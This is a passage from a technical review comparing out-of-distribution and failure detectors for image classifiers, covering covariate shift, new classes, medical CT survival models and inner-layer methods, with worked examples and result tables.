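They then separated the pictures the classifier labelled correctly from those it got wrong. ViM's scores for the two groups overlapped heavily, while MSP's were further apart. They also calculated the average accuracy and detector score for each of the 54 combinations of lighting and manual camera settings in the test set. With MSP and ODIN, the average score rose with accuracy, as it should in failure detection. This relationship was weaker for ReAct, ASH and ViM. ViM's scores rose sharply as accuracy approached zero, so ViM tended to accept pictures taken at settings where the classifier was almost always wrong.

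That is a failure under both goals, since those pictures are both shifted and mislabelled. ViM did well on sketches, by contrast. Baek and colleagues suggest that ViM responds to unfamiliar features, whereas a badly exposed photograph contains familiar features in unfamiliar proportions. A nearly black picture might also produce only weak features, leaving little for ViM to penalise. Neither explanation was tested directly.

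MSP, ODIN and ReAct had consistently higher F1 scores than ViM and ASH across the camera settings. As with Averly and Chao's results, part of any rise in F1 from one setting to another reflects higher accuracy. At any one setting, all five detectors score the same predictions, so differences in accuracy can't explain their ranking.

The ranking changed when Baek and colleagues tested the detectors on five collections of new classes, with ViM now ahead of MSP, ODIN, ReAct and ASH. They suggest that years of developing detectors for new classes may have made the detectors worse at handling covariate shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports a related conflict, in which detectors set to reject most new classes also discarded many correctly classified shifted images.

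When Baek and colleagues repeated the tests with ResNet-18 and two transformers, the ranking on ImageNet-ES stayed much the same. But on new classes, ViM did notably worse with ResNet-18 than with EfficientNet-B0, and ASH lagged behind the other detectors with the transformers. MSP's advantage over ViM at finding mistakes in badly exposed pictures therefore seems fairly general, while ViM's advantage on new classes depends on the classifier.

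### Medical scans with reversed scores

The image classifiers discussed so far choose one class from a list, whereas *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on models that predict how long patients with head and neck cancer will go without one of four events: death, or the return of the cancer locally, regionally or in distant parts of the body. The data were computed tomography (CT) scans, which are made from X-rays taken at many angles, of 2,366 patients. The shifts were changes in four scanner settings: pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current. Each of the 16 combinations of setting and event had its own model and a test set of 100 familiar and 100 shifted scans.

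Each model's accuracy here is its concordance index, roughly the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who has the event sooner. Guessing gives 0.5. Changing the slice thickness from 2 to 2.5 millimetres hardly changed the index for overall survival, which went from 0.658 to 0.657. A detector that flagged all the thicker scans would therefore warn doctors about predictions that were roughly as accurate as usual. In contrast, a change in exposure time lowered the index for distant recurrence from 0.89 to 0.59.

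The exact figures are uncertain because the test sets are small. Of the 2,366 patients, 293 had a distant recurrence, so a group of 100 would include only about 12 patients with one. The scanner settings weren't assigned at random, so patients scanned with different settings may have differed in other ways. The experiment gives good reason to think the harm varies with the setting, but it cannot establish that thicker slices are harmless.

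Several detectors ranked the scans in the wrong order. The energy score's AUROC was below 50% in 15 of the 16 combinations, meaning that shifted scans usually scored as more familiar than unshifted ones. Its AUROC was 38% for overall survival with a different exposure time. With 100 scans in each group, chance typically moves an AUROC about four points from 50%, so the 38% is probably a real reversal.

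Zhao and colleagues attribute the energy score's failure to how the survival model works. The model divides time into eight intervals and computes logits that describe when the event is likely to occur. Most patients survive the early intervals, so training makes the corresponding logits strongly negative for familiar scans. On shifted scans, these logits are closer to zero, and therefore larger. Larger logits often indicate a familiar input in a classifier, and the energy score is based on that pattern, so using it here leads to shifted scans being accepted.

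The paper's own detector, HazardDev, adds up the predicted risk over all the intervals, subtracts the training average and flags patients with high totals. It had the highest average AUROC for all four outcomes, between 56% and 59%. But reversing the energy score would give almost the same results. For overall survival under the four shifts, the reversed energy score would have AUROCs of 60.6%, 61.9%, 54.1% and 58.0%, compared with 60.4%, 62.4%, 54.2% and 58.0% for HazardDev. HazardDev therefore outperforms energy mainly because its score has the right sign for these shifts.

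Shifted scans may not have higher predicted risk elsewhere. HazardDev flags patients whose predicted risk is high, so it would also flag a very ill patient scanned with familiar settings, and it would miss a shift that made patients look healthier. Two of the paper's captions also contradict each other on whether shifted scans have higher or lower predicted risk.

The shifts that reduced accuracy the most weren't reliably the easiest to detect. Across the 16 combinations, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and HazardDev's performance was 0.26, or 0.05 when calculated from ranks. Noise in both measurements would weaken any real relationship, so these figures don't prove that detectability and harm are unrelated, but they give a hospital little reason to treat a detector's alarm as a measure of harm.

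Shift was more closely linked to harm in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which used features from large pretrained vision models to flag unusual road images, including those with covariate shifts or unfamiliar content. Removing the flagged images improved the performance of a network that labels each part of a road scene, and stricter filtering improved it further. The benefit depends on the driving system having a safe alternative when it rejects an image.

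### Newer classifiers

Averly and Chao's results are from 2023, and Baek and colleagues' are from 2024. Newer classifiers are often much more accurate on shifted images, so rejecting every shifted image discards more correct predictions. In Baek and colleagues' tests on pictures taken with manual camera settings, ResNet-50 was 50.2% accurate, while the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on 142 million images, was 79.6% accurate. If a system discards every flagged prediction, perfect covariate shift detection would lose about 50 correct answers per 100 pictures with ResNet-50 and 80 with DINOv2. At the best camera settings, DINOv2 was 94.2% accurate, almost the same as its 94.7% on the original photographs.

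Models trained with newer methods still need failure detection. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) tested a ResNet-50 with the weights from its newer training recipe on 1,000 photographs corrupted in 15 ways at three severities. The model's error rate ranged from 24.7% for slight changes in brightness to 93.0% for severe impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Flagging every image would reject about three correct answers for each mistake caught under the brightness changes, but hardly any under the severe noise.

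## Do detectors respond to the shift or to the mistake?

On sketches, ViM detected the shift more easily than the mistakes, while MSP did the opposite. If many detectors behave like ViM, failure detection is harder for them than shift detection, and results for MSP alone are misleading. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky concluded that recent detectors are more sensitive to a change of style than to a new class.

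Most tests can't show whether a detector responds to new classes or to a new style, because they change both at once. For example, close-up pictures of textures differ from ImageNet photographs in both subject and look, so a detector for a classifier trained on ImageNet can do well by responding to either. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore needed images of new classes that look just like ImageNet photographs.

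### New classes in a familiar style

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are part of a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, whose images were all gathered in the same way. The new classes came from the rest of this collection, so their images should match ImageNet's in style. The hard part was making sure that the classes were new.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed every class that contains one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes or falls within one. "Frozen dessert", for instance, includes the ImageNet class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because WordNet, the hierarchy of words from which ImageNet takes its labels, classifies animals inconsistently. The class "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet doesn't list cattle under it. They removed some other classes because they were new only in a technical sense. For example, a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect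 have learned to tell animals from vehicles, which makes a cat an unusual member of a known class.

They then compared the remaining candidates with ImageNet's classes by eye. Violas are nearly indistinguishable from violins, and almost every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is already an ImageNet class. Choosing the classes took 20 hours, and a final search for mislabelled images took another six. The finished dataset, also called ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images from 637 classes. It still differs from ImageNet in subject matter, since many ImageNet classes are animals and none of the new ones are.

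The advantage of newer detectors mostly disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. On OpenImage-O, a hand-checked set of new classes from a different source, ViM had an AUROC of 88.9%, against 84.6% for MSP. On ImageNet-OOD, both got 79.8%. ASH went from 5.5 points ahead of MSP to 0.3 behind. All these figures are averages over 13 convolutional networks. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky looked at the images on which the detectors disagreed most and found that ViM tended to flag pictures resembling textures, and ASH pictures resembling text. OpenImage-O seems to contain more images in an unfamiliar style, which would have helped both detectors.

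### Style changes at equal distance

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky next compared the new classes with ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of known classes. To measure how unusual an image looks without relying on the classifier, they used a separate network trained without labels on photographs from outside ImageNet. They defined an image's distance as the gap between its features and those of the nearest ImageNet image. They then divided each collection into 100 groups of images at similar distances and measured how well each detector distinguished each group from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

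More distant groups were generally easier to detect. But at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the artistic renditions better than the new classes. To measure the gap, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky fitted a straight line to each collection's results:

AUROC = α + β × distance

For energy, the 95% confidence interval for α was 0.850 to 0.874 on ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 on ImageNet-OOD. The two datasets' intervals also didn't overlap for ViM or ReAct, but they did for MSP.

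The difference in α, about 0.095 for energy, is the gap at distance zero, and it applies at other distances only if the two lines are parallel. The distance measure is also questionable, because the separate network was trained to give similar features to cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of the same photograph, and so to ignore some changes of style. It may therefore place a cartoon closer to a photograph than a person would, so the visual change could still be bigger in ImageNet-R at equal distance.

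They also gave an example that needs no distance measure. A ResNet-50 correctly labelled an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and four detectors each scored it higher than 99% of the new-class images. After a zoom, the classifier still answered "ostrich" with 98% confidence. MSP still scored the photograph higher than 95.3% of the new-class images, but energy scored it higher than only 83.7%, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%. With thresholds that reject three quarters of the new-class images, MSP and energy would accept the zoomed ostrich, while ViM and ReAct would reject it even though the classifier labelled it correctly.

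### Detectors on untrained networks

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. They argue that an untrained network has no training distribution, so no image should score as more familiar than another and every AUROC should be about 50%. This held for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors scored heavily blurred photographs as less familiar than clean ones, and noisy photographs and artistic renditions as more familiar. Even random filters probably respond more strongly to images with more fine detail, which blur removes and noise adds.

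The experiment shows that style can affect detector scores without any learning, but it is weaker evidence about detectors in use. A feature-based detector compares an image with stored features from real training images, so it has a reference even if the network is random. Training can also reverse the effect. The trained ResNet-50 in the distance comparison made artistic renditions look less familiar than ordinary photographs, while the untrained networks made them look more familiar.

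### Correct answers lost on corrupted photographs

To test failure detection, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky mixed the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C with the new classes of ImageNet-OOD. Averaged over the 13 networks, MSP had the highest AUROC, 80.8%, which agrees with Averly and Chao's finding that it generally does best at this task. Energy got 75.5%, ViM 70.7% and the Mahalanobis detector 57.1%. KNN, which uses the distance to nearby training examples, got 51.9%, barely better than guessing.

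They also set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 75% of the new-class images, then counted how many of the classifier's correct answers it discarded. The last column of the table shows the second figure minus the first.

| Detector | Discarded, clean ImageNet | Discarded, ImageNet-C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 35.6 points |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 48.1 points |
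| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 63.1 points |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 32.7 points |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 34.5 points |

ViM, Mahalanobis and KNN rejected corrupted photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly more often than they rejected photographs of unknown objects. Anyone using one of these detectors to catch new classes would lose most of the classifier's correct answers on badly corrupted images. Even MSP rejected more than half of those correct answers.

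These results don't measure covariate shift detection directly, because Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky did not test whether the detectors could separate clean photographs from shifted ones. A detector may discard most corrupted photographs because it responds to corruption or because it discards most photographs of any kind. KNN discards 92.3% of the correctly classified images in ImageNet-C, but it also discards 57.8% of the correctly classified clean images. Judged by the difference between these two rates, KNN responds to corruption about as much as MSP does and much less than ViM does.

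The same figures give a rough AUROC for detecting the shift. If a detector outputs only "accept" or "flag", and ties count as half, its AUROC is (1 + D)/2, where D is the difference between the two discard rates. For ViM this is (1 + 0.631)/2, or 82%, which is 11 points higher than its AUROC for failure detection. KNN gets 67% for shift against 51.9% for failures, and Mahalanobis 66% against 57.1%. MSP scores higher on failures, with 80.8% against 68% for shift.

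This comparison is rough because the failure test includes new classes, while the shift estimate uses a single threshold and covers only images that the classifier gets right. But a single threshold usually understates AUROC, and Gabetni and colleagues directly measured 78% for a nearest-neighbour baseline on ImageNet-C, which is higher than the 67% estimated here. So the mistakes seem harder for these feature-based detectors to find than the corruption.

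The maximum logit showed the same pattern that Xia and Bouganis found with energy, improving at new-class detection by getting worse at finding mistakes. On clean photographs mixed with ImageNet-OOD, it beat MSP at new-class detection by 80.5% to 79.8%. Its advantage came from the classifier's mistakes, which it separated from new classes with an AUROC of 61.8%, against 54.7% for MSP. It was slightly worse than MSP at separating correct answers from new classes (86.3% against 86.9%) and much worse at separating correct answers from mistakes (77.7% against 86.4%).

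### Earlier benchmarks for failures

MSP also led in an earlier benchmark, FD-Shifts. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues built it in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) to compare methods from four research fields that had rarely tested against each other. They trained classifiers on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and microscope slides of tissue. The shifts included image corruptions, new varieties of known classes, such as unfamiliar breeds of animal, and entirely new classes.

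They graded each detector by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over acceptance thresholds. For the ten images, this means accepting the highest-scoring image, then the top two, and so on up to all ten, and averaging the ten error rates. The MSP scores give an AURC of 0.20. A detector that ranked all six right answers above the four wrong ones would get 0.11, the lowest value possible with this classifier. A more accurate classifier also lowers AURC, even if the detector is no better at ranking its answers.

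Jaeger and colleagues report AURC multiplied by 1,000. With a transformer classifier on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, MSP scored 69, the maximum logit 79 and Mahalanobis 83. On unfamiliar varieties of ImageNet classes, the scores were 105, 120 and 159. Either MSP or its average over 50 runs, with random network units switched off in each, was the best or close to the best method on every kind of test except new classes. Methods designed for OOD detection led only when the new classes were very different from the training data.

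They also found that rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. Transformers are often so confident that 32-bit arithmetic rounds many different probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, this lowered MSP's AUROC for detecting mistakes from 94.9% to 85.9%. Storing the logits as 64-bit numbers before applying softmax fixed nearly all of the problem.

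More recent work suggests that MSP's lead extends from photographs to video. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested classifiers that recognise human actions from video and a record of how each part of the picture moves. MSP beat both energy and the maximum logit on three of four datasets. Where its margin was largest, its AUROC was 87.3%, compared with 80.1% for energy. On the fourth dataset, a set of kitchen videos, all three were within half a point of each other. These tests used ordinary inputs, so they don't show whether MSP keeps its lead when the video inputs are shifted.

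### Outlier-Aware Accuracy

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) measured covariate shift detection directly, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Energy had an AUROC of 68.1% on ImageNet-C and 87.0% on ImageNet-R, compared with 64.6% and 80.5% for MSP. Energy was therefore better than MSP at detecting the shift, although it was worse at detecting failures in the tests by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky.

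Together, the two studies suggest that whether shift or failure is harder to detect depends on the kind of shift as well as the detector. On ImageNet-R, the energy score had an AUROC of 87.0% for detecting shift and 66.4% for detecting failures. On ImageNet-C, the figures were 68.1% and 75.5%. The studies used different networks, and the failure tests included new classes, so small gaps mean little. But it is hard to attribute the 20-point gap on ImageNet-R to these differences in setup alone. ImageNet-R's artistic renditions look very different from photographs, whereas many of ImageNet-C's corruptions barely change the image.

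Wang and colleagues also wanted a measure that would reward a classifier for handling shifted images as well as a detector for catching the ones it gets wrong. Their Outlier-Aware Accuracy counts two kinds of success at a given threshold:

- accepted images that the classifier labels correctly;
- flagged images that are shifted and that the classifier labels wrongly.

It then divides the total by the number of test images. With an MSP threshold of 0.8, the ten-image example has five successes of the first kind and three of the second, for a score of 0.8. Perfect covariate shift detection would score only 0.7, because flagging the slightly blurred dog and the horse in fog would lose two correct answers. Perfect failure detection would score 0.9. No detector can reach 1 in this example, because the pony is a clean image with a wrong answer and adds nothing to the score whether it is accepted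 or flagged.

Averaged over all thresholds, MSP scored 0.661, the maximum logit 0.658 and energy 0.655. MSP did best on this measure, which takes mistakes into account, although energy detected the shift better with the same classifier. The differences in score are tiny, however, and the average includes thresholds that accept or reject almost everything, where the detector's ranking hardly matters.

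### Training for shifts and new classes together

A deployed classifier may make mistakes on corrupted images and also encounter new classes, and training it to handle one problem can make the other worse. Outlier exposure, for example, has a poor record in failure detection. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way it compresses the range of confidence on known classes, which makes right and wrong answers harder to separate.

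In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang try to avoid this conflict by training the two skills separately. They freeze a trained classifier and add low-rank adapters, which are small corrections to its weights. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted layer multiplies it by W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 entries, while B and A have 2,048 each at the size Zhu and Zhang use. They leave A at its random starting values and train only B.

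One adapter learns from AugMix, a method that alters training images in several ways and penalises the classifier if its predictions change. The other learns from outlier exposure. Zhu and Zhang then add a weighted average of the two corrections to the original network:

combined correction = (1 − α) × AugMix correction + α × outlier correction

The paper sets α to 0.5, but a user who cares more about new classes can raise it without retraining. The detector score is still the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

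They tested failure detection on mixtures of corrupted and new-class images, combining 15 types of corruption with six new-class collections. The table gives average results for CIFAR-100 at corruption severity 3 of 5, with AURC again multiplied by 1,000.

| Training | AURC (lower is better) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 279 | 76.7% |
| AugMix adapter only | 178 | 82.3% |
| Outlier adapter only | 259 | 82.1% |
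| Both adapters | 172 | 84.4% |

Combining the adapters improved AUROC by about two points over either one alone. The large fall in AURC came almost entirely from AugMix, which trains the classifier to give the right answer on altered images. In this test, TrustLoRA may therefore help more by preventing mistakes than by detecting them.

Keeping the two skills separate wasn't always better than training the whole network on both objectives at once, which Zhu and Zhang also tried. At the mildest severity, TrustLoRA had the better AURC, 130 against 139 (lower is better), but at the next severity the jointly trained network did better, 143 against 149. TrustLoRA had the higher AUROC at both. The gains were smaller in their ImageNet tests, which used only mild frost. With 200 classes, AUROC rose from 92.6% for the standard classifier to 93.9% for TrustLoRA.

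The experiment also compares detector scores on the same AugMix-adapted network, so differences in accuracy can't affect the ranking. At the third severity level on CIFAR-100, MSP's AUROC was 82.3%, compared with 81.2% for the maximum logit, 79.4% for energy and 78.2% for KNN.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use one score to catch mistakes on ordinary inputs and a separate OOD score to catch new classes. They found that classifiers were substantially more reliable with two scores than with one. The OOD score helped a lot when the new inputs were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

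### Finding new classes when every image is shifted

If a driving system encounters an unknown vehicle in fog, the known vehicles around it are in fog too, so a detector that responds to fog will flag them all. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* introduces DART, a method for finding new classes when the same shift affects both familiar and unfamiliar objects. This task is a form of full-spectrum detection.

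DART processes images in batches and keeps two prototypes, one for known classes and one for new ones. Each prototype is an average of image features. It works as follows:

1. In the first batch, DART uses MSP to divide the images into two groups, choosing the cut that makes their average scores differ most relative to the groups' sizes. The average features of the two groups become the prototypes.
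2. For each image in the next batch, it measures the distance d₁ to the known prototype and d₂ to the new one. The score is 1 − d₁/(d₁ + d₂), so an image at distances of 3 and 6 scores 0.67.
3. It divides the batch again using these scores, leaves out extreme images and moves each prototype towards the average of its new group.

The prototypes move as the weather changes. DART repeats the process at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because blur and noise disrupt different layers. It also checks from time to time whether the two prototypes have swapped, and switches them back if they have.

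The main tests used ImageNet photographs and five collections of new classes, all with the same severe corruption. DART's average AUROC was 89.1%, compared with 80.0% for ODIN, the next best, and 72.8% for MSP. ViM fell from 87.6% on clean images to 30.3%, and KNN fell to 37.8%. Both scored corrupted images of new classes as more familiar than corrupted images of known ones. The paper suggests that statistics from clean training images no longer fit corrupted ones. That explains a fall towards 50%, which is chance level, but not why the ranking reversed so strongly.

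DART's advantage was much smaller on ImageNet-O, whose images come from the same larger collection as ImageNet. Its AUROC there was 66.6%, less than one point ahead of the best rival. ImageNet-O is difficult partly because its images were chosen for fooling MSP, which DART uses for its first division. But the other four collections also differ from ImageNet in style and subject matter, even after both receive the same corruption, and DART may be using those differences. ImageNet-OOD was designed to remove such differences, so testing DART on corrupted copies of its images would help show whether DART relies on those differences.

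DART also depends on what each batch contains. The main tests used equal numbers of known-class and new-class images, but new classes are usually rare in practice. With a more careful start, DART still worked when only 1% of the images came from new classes. When the new-class images came from all five collections at once, its AUROC fell to 68.1%, because a single prototype had to represent very different kinds of image.

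## Can a classifier's inner layers reveal a shift that its answer hides?

A classifier can give a sharp photograph of a dog and a blurred one the same label with the same confidence, even though the two images produce different activations in its inner layers. A detector that uses those activations could flag the blurred photograph when confidence alone would not distinguish it from the sharp one.

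The early layers of a deep network respond mostly to edges, colours and textures in an image, and later ones to larger patterns such as ears or wheels. The last layer before the logits outputs the feature vector f, a list of numbers. Training adjusts all the layers to reduce labelling errors, so information about blur or camera noise remains at the end only by accident or because it helps predict the label.

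The step from features to logits can hide a shift completely. The logits are Wf + b, where f is the vector of features, W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b is a vector of constants. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features but only 1,000 classes, so f can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. If blur moves f only in those directions, every score based on the logits alone stays the same.

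Information can also disappear earlier, and no layer can restore what a previous one has lost. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle, the data processing inequality, in a theory of how to design features for detectors. It also suggests why detectors rarely work directly on pixels. Images vary in many ways that have nothing to do with the shift, and a detector that responds to all of them will raise false alarms. An early layer holds at least as much information about the shift as a later one, but that information may be harder to extract.

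### Four common scores

The clean dog photograph in the first example had logits of 4, 2 and 1. Its energy score is

energy = ln(e⁴ + e² + e¹) = ln 64.7 = 4.17

Unlike MSP, energy depends on the overall level of the logits, but it still can't detect a movement of f that leaves them unchanged.

The Mahalanobis detector uses f directly. Let μ_c be the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the training features vary around their class averages in each direction. The score is

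S = −min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

This score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, negated so that familiar images score higher. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the squared distance in each direction by the usual variance in that direction. A common variant, relative Mahalanobis, subtracts the distance to the average of all the training images.

The nearest-neighbour detector, KNN, doesn't assume that each class forms a single cloud around its average. It rescales every feature vector to length 1, giving z = f/‖f‖, and finds the k-th closest training vector, z₍ₖ₎:

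S = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

After rescaling to unit length, the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle θ between them. The squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so two vectors are 0.2 apart when their cosine is 0.98 and 1 apart when it is 0.5.

ViM bases its penalty on the residual r, the part of f that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features. The score is

S = ln Σⱼ e^(lⱼ) − α‖r‖

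where l₁, l₂ and so on are the logits. The constant α makes the average penalty on training images equal to their average largest logit. Suppose the penalty is 3 for the sharp dog and 6 for a blurred copy with identical logits. The sharp dog scores 4.17 − 3 = 1.17, and the blurred one scores −1.83. MSP and energy cannot tell these two images apart, but ViM can.

### Separating style from class

Some methods try to separate two questions that an ordinary logit mixes together, namely which class an image belongs to and whether it comes from the training distribution at all. Hsu and colleagues built Generalized ODIN around an identity from probability theory:

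p(y | d = in, x) = p(y, d = in | x) / p(d = in | x)

An ordinary classifier learns only the left-hand side, the probability of class y given that the input is in-distribution. Generalized ODIN imitates the fraction on the right by computing each logit as a ratio, lᵢ = hᵢ(x)/g(x), where hᵢ is specific to class i and g is shared by all classes. In one version, hᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the weights for class i. The network learns h and g from ordinary labelled images, and the detector uses either g or the largest hᵢ as its score.

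Suppose a clean photograph of a dog has cosines h of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and g = 0.2. Dividing h by g gives logits of 4, 2 and 1. Suppose a sketch of a dog has cosines of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and g = 0.1. Its logits are the same, and so is its MSP, but its largest h is 0.4 instead of 0.8, which reveals the shift. However, the training loss depends only on the ratio of h to g, and the network trains only on clean images, so nothing guarantees that h and g will change this way on a sketch.

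Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, object that Generalized ODIN recognises both kinds of shift but doesn't separate them. They derive one score for covariate shift and another for concept shift, their term for semantic shift. They start by measuring how far the classifier's probabilities are from complete indecision, in which each of the M classes gets a probability of 1/M. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

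KL = ln Σⱼ e^(lⱼ) − mean logit − ln M

The first term, the energy score, always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus ln M. If C is the largest logit minus the mean logit, the divergence therefore lies between C − ln M and C. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, C is 1.67 and the divergence is 4.17 − 2.33 − 1.10 = 0.74.

If we leave out the constants b, each logit is the length of the feature vector, times the length of that class's weight vector wᵢ, times the cosine of the angle φᵢ between them. The length of f appears in every logit, so it can be taken outside:

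C = ‖f‖ × (maxⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ cos φⱼ − averageᵢ ‖wᵢ‖ cos φᵢ)

The length ‖f‖ is the covariate score, and the expression in brackets is the concept score. Tian and colleagues expect a corrupted image to activate the network more weakly, which shortens f. They expect an image of a new class to produce an f that points less clearly towards any one class. C alone could not show which kind of shift had occurred, because an image with a covariate score of 10 and a concept score of 0.167 has the same C as one with a covariate score of 5 and a concept score of 0.333.

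They tested the scores for covariate shift on CIFAR-10-C at increasing severity. For concept shift, they divided the CIFAR-100 classes into ten groups by how close their names are in meaning to those of the CIFAR-10 classes. They also developed a training method, Geometric ODIN, that makes lengths and angles more sensitive to shift without training on shifted images.

The assumption about weaker activation doesn't hold for every network. When Guille-Escuret and colleagues used the length of the logit vector, a related quantity, to detect corrupted images, they got an AUROC of 83% with a ResNet-50 but only 40% with a vision transformer (ViT). Vision transformers usually normalise their features just before the final layer, which removes most of the differences in their length.

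### Blending a test image with training images

Gokhale and colleagues look for hidden shifts without using the inner layers. Their method, Domain Interpolation Sensitivity (DIS), blends the test image with training images and measures how well the classifier's original answer survives. The steps are:

1. Classify the test image x and record the predicted class.
2. Choose 16 training images at random and blend each one, xᵢ, with the test image pixel by pixel: εxᵢ + (1 − ε)x. The share ε rises from 0 to 0.20 in steps of 0.05.
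3. At each ε, average the probability of the originally predicted class over the 16 blends.
4. Plot this average against ε and use the area under the curve as the detector score.

Suppose a clean dog image and a sketch both start with a probability of 0.84. If the clean image's probability falls to 0.82, 0.80, 0.77 and then 0.74, the area is 0.159. If the sketch's falls to 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 and then 0.45, the area is 0.130, so the sketch scores lower even though the original predictions were equally confident.

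The benchmark uses datasets that researchers use to test whether classifiers generalise to new styles. For each dataset, the classifier trained on one style and the detector had to flag all the others. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and its classifier trained on the photographs. OfficeHome contains real images, art, clipart and product pictures. ColoredMNIST contains handwritten digits, with varying relationships between colour and digit. For text, a classifier learned to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews, and the detector had to flag reviews from three other sites. The table gives AUROCs.

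| Shifted inputs | MSP | Energy | DIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 61.1% | 61.1% | 61.8% |
| OfficeHome | 62.6% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
| ColoredMNIST | 59.4% | 59.2% | 59.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 79.7% | 78.3% | 92.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 61.3% | 60.4% | 71.8% |
| IMDB reviews | 67.2% | 67.0% | 62.2% |

DIS hardly improves on MSP for images, perhaps because the curve starts at the MSP and covers only light blending. Every detector failed on the PACS cartoons, with AUROCs between 40% and 43%, so cartoons usually scored as more familiar than photographs.

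The gains on text are much larger, but text length may explain some of them. DIS swaps words or parts of words one at a time, up to a quarter of the review, so longer reviews take more steps. Gokhale and colleagues don't say whether they divided the area by the number of steps. If they didn't, short reviews would tend to score low and long ones high, regardless of style. Rotten Tomatoes reviews are typically a single sentence and IMDB reviews are often several paragraphs, so this effect would fit the large gain on one and the loss on the other.

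Gokhale and colleagues also conclude that newer detectors are much worse than MSP at detecting covariate shift. That is too strong for energy, which was within 0.2 points of MSP on two of the three image datasets. Wang and colleagues found that energy detected both corruptions and artistic renditions better than MSP with an ImageNet classifier. The ranking seems to depend on the classifier and the shift.

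### Using several layers at once

Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector at different depths on BROAD, their benchmark of five types of shift. One version used the first block of layers, another the last layer, and a third averaged the distances from all layers with equal weight. The last column of the table covers photographs of objects from at least two known classes, such as a dog beside a cat.

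| Layers used | Corruptions, ViT | Corruptions, ResNet-50 | Several known classes, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 31.5% | 76.5% | 63.4% |
| Last layer | 83.3% | 75.2% | 63.4% |
| All layers | 95.6% | 89.4% | 26.1% |

Averaging all the layers detected corruptions much better than the last layer alone. The average reached 95.6% with the ViT, even though the first block alone ranked the images in the wrong order, so the middle layers probably contributed most of the improvement. But the same average did far worse than chance on photographs containing several known classes.

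Inner layers also helped detect adversarial images, in which an attacker makes very slight pixel changes chosen to make the classifier fail. The correct label stays the same, so this counts as covariate shift. One attack reduced the ViT's accuracy from 85% to 0.4%. Averaged over several attacks, MSP detected the altered images with an AUROC of 58%, compared with 86% for the all-layer Mahalanobis detector. Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the detector can design the changes to evade it too.

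*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAID, a newer method that uses sparse autoencoders to extract information from several layers. It was motivated partly by maps of a ViT's internal signals, which suggested that the last layer loses information about corruption. Corrupted photographs mostly overlapped with clean ones in the last layer, but were more clearly separated in layers 4 and 7, where they also clustered by type of corruption. Such maps can exaggerate gaps because they reduce many dimensions to two, so they are a reason to test the middle layers but not proof that a detector will work there.

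An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns its input into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that code. In the sparse version that SAID uses, the encoder keeps only the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. The hope is that each entry will then stand for one recognisable thing, such as spiders on webs or bright yellow and orange colours. SAID works as follows:

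1. Run the training images through the finished classifier and store the activations, the numbers that each chosen layer produces.
2. Train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer to rebuild those activations, then keep only its encoder. For the ViT, each code has 2,048 entries, of which 128 or 384 can be active. For ResNet-50 it has 1,024, of which 64 or 96 can be active.
3. For every class and layer, average the codes of the training images in that class. Call the result μ_c,l for class c and layer l.
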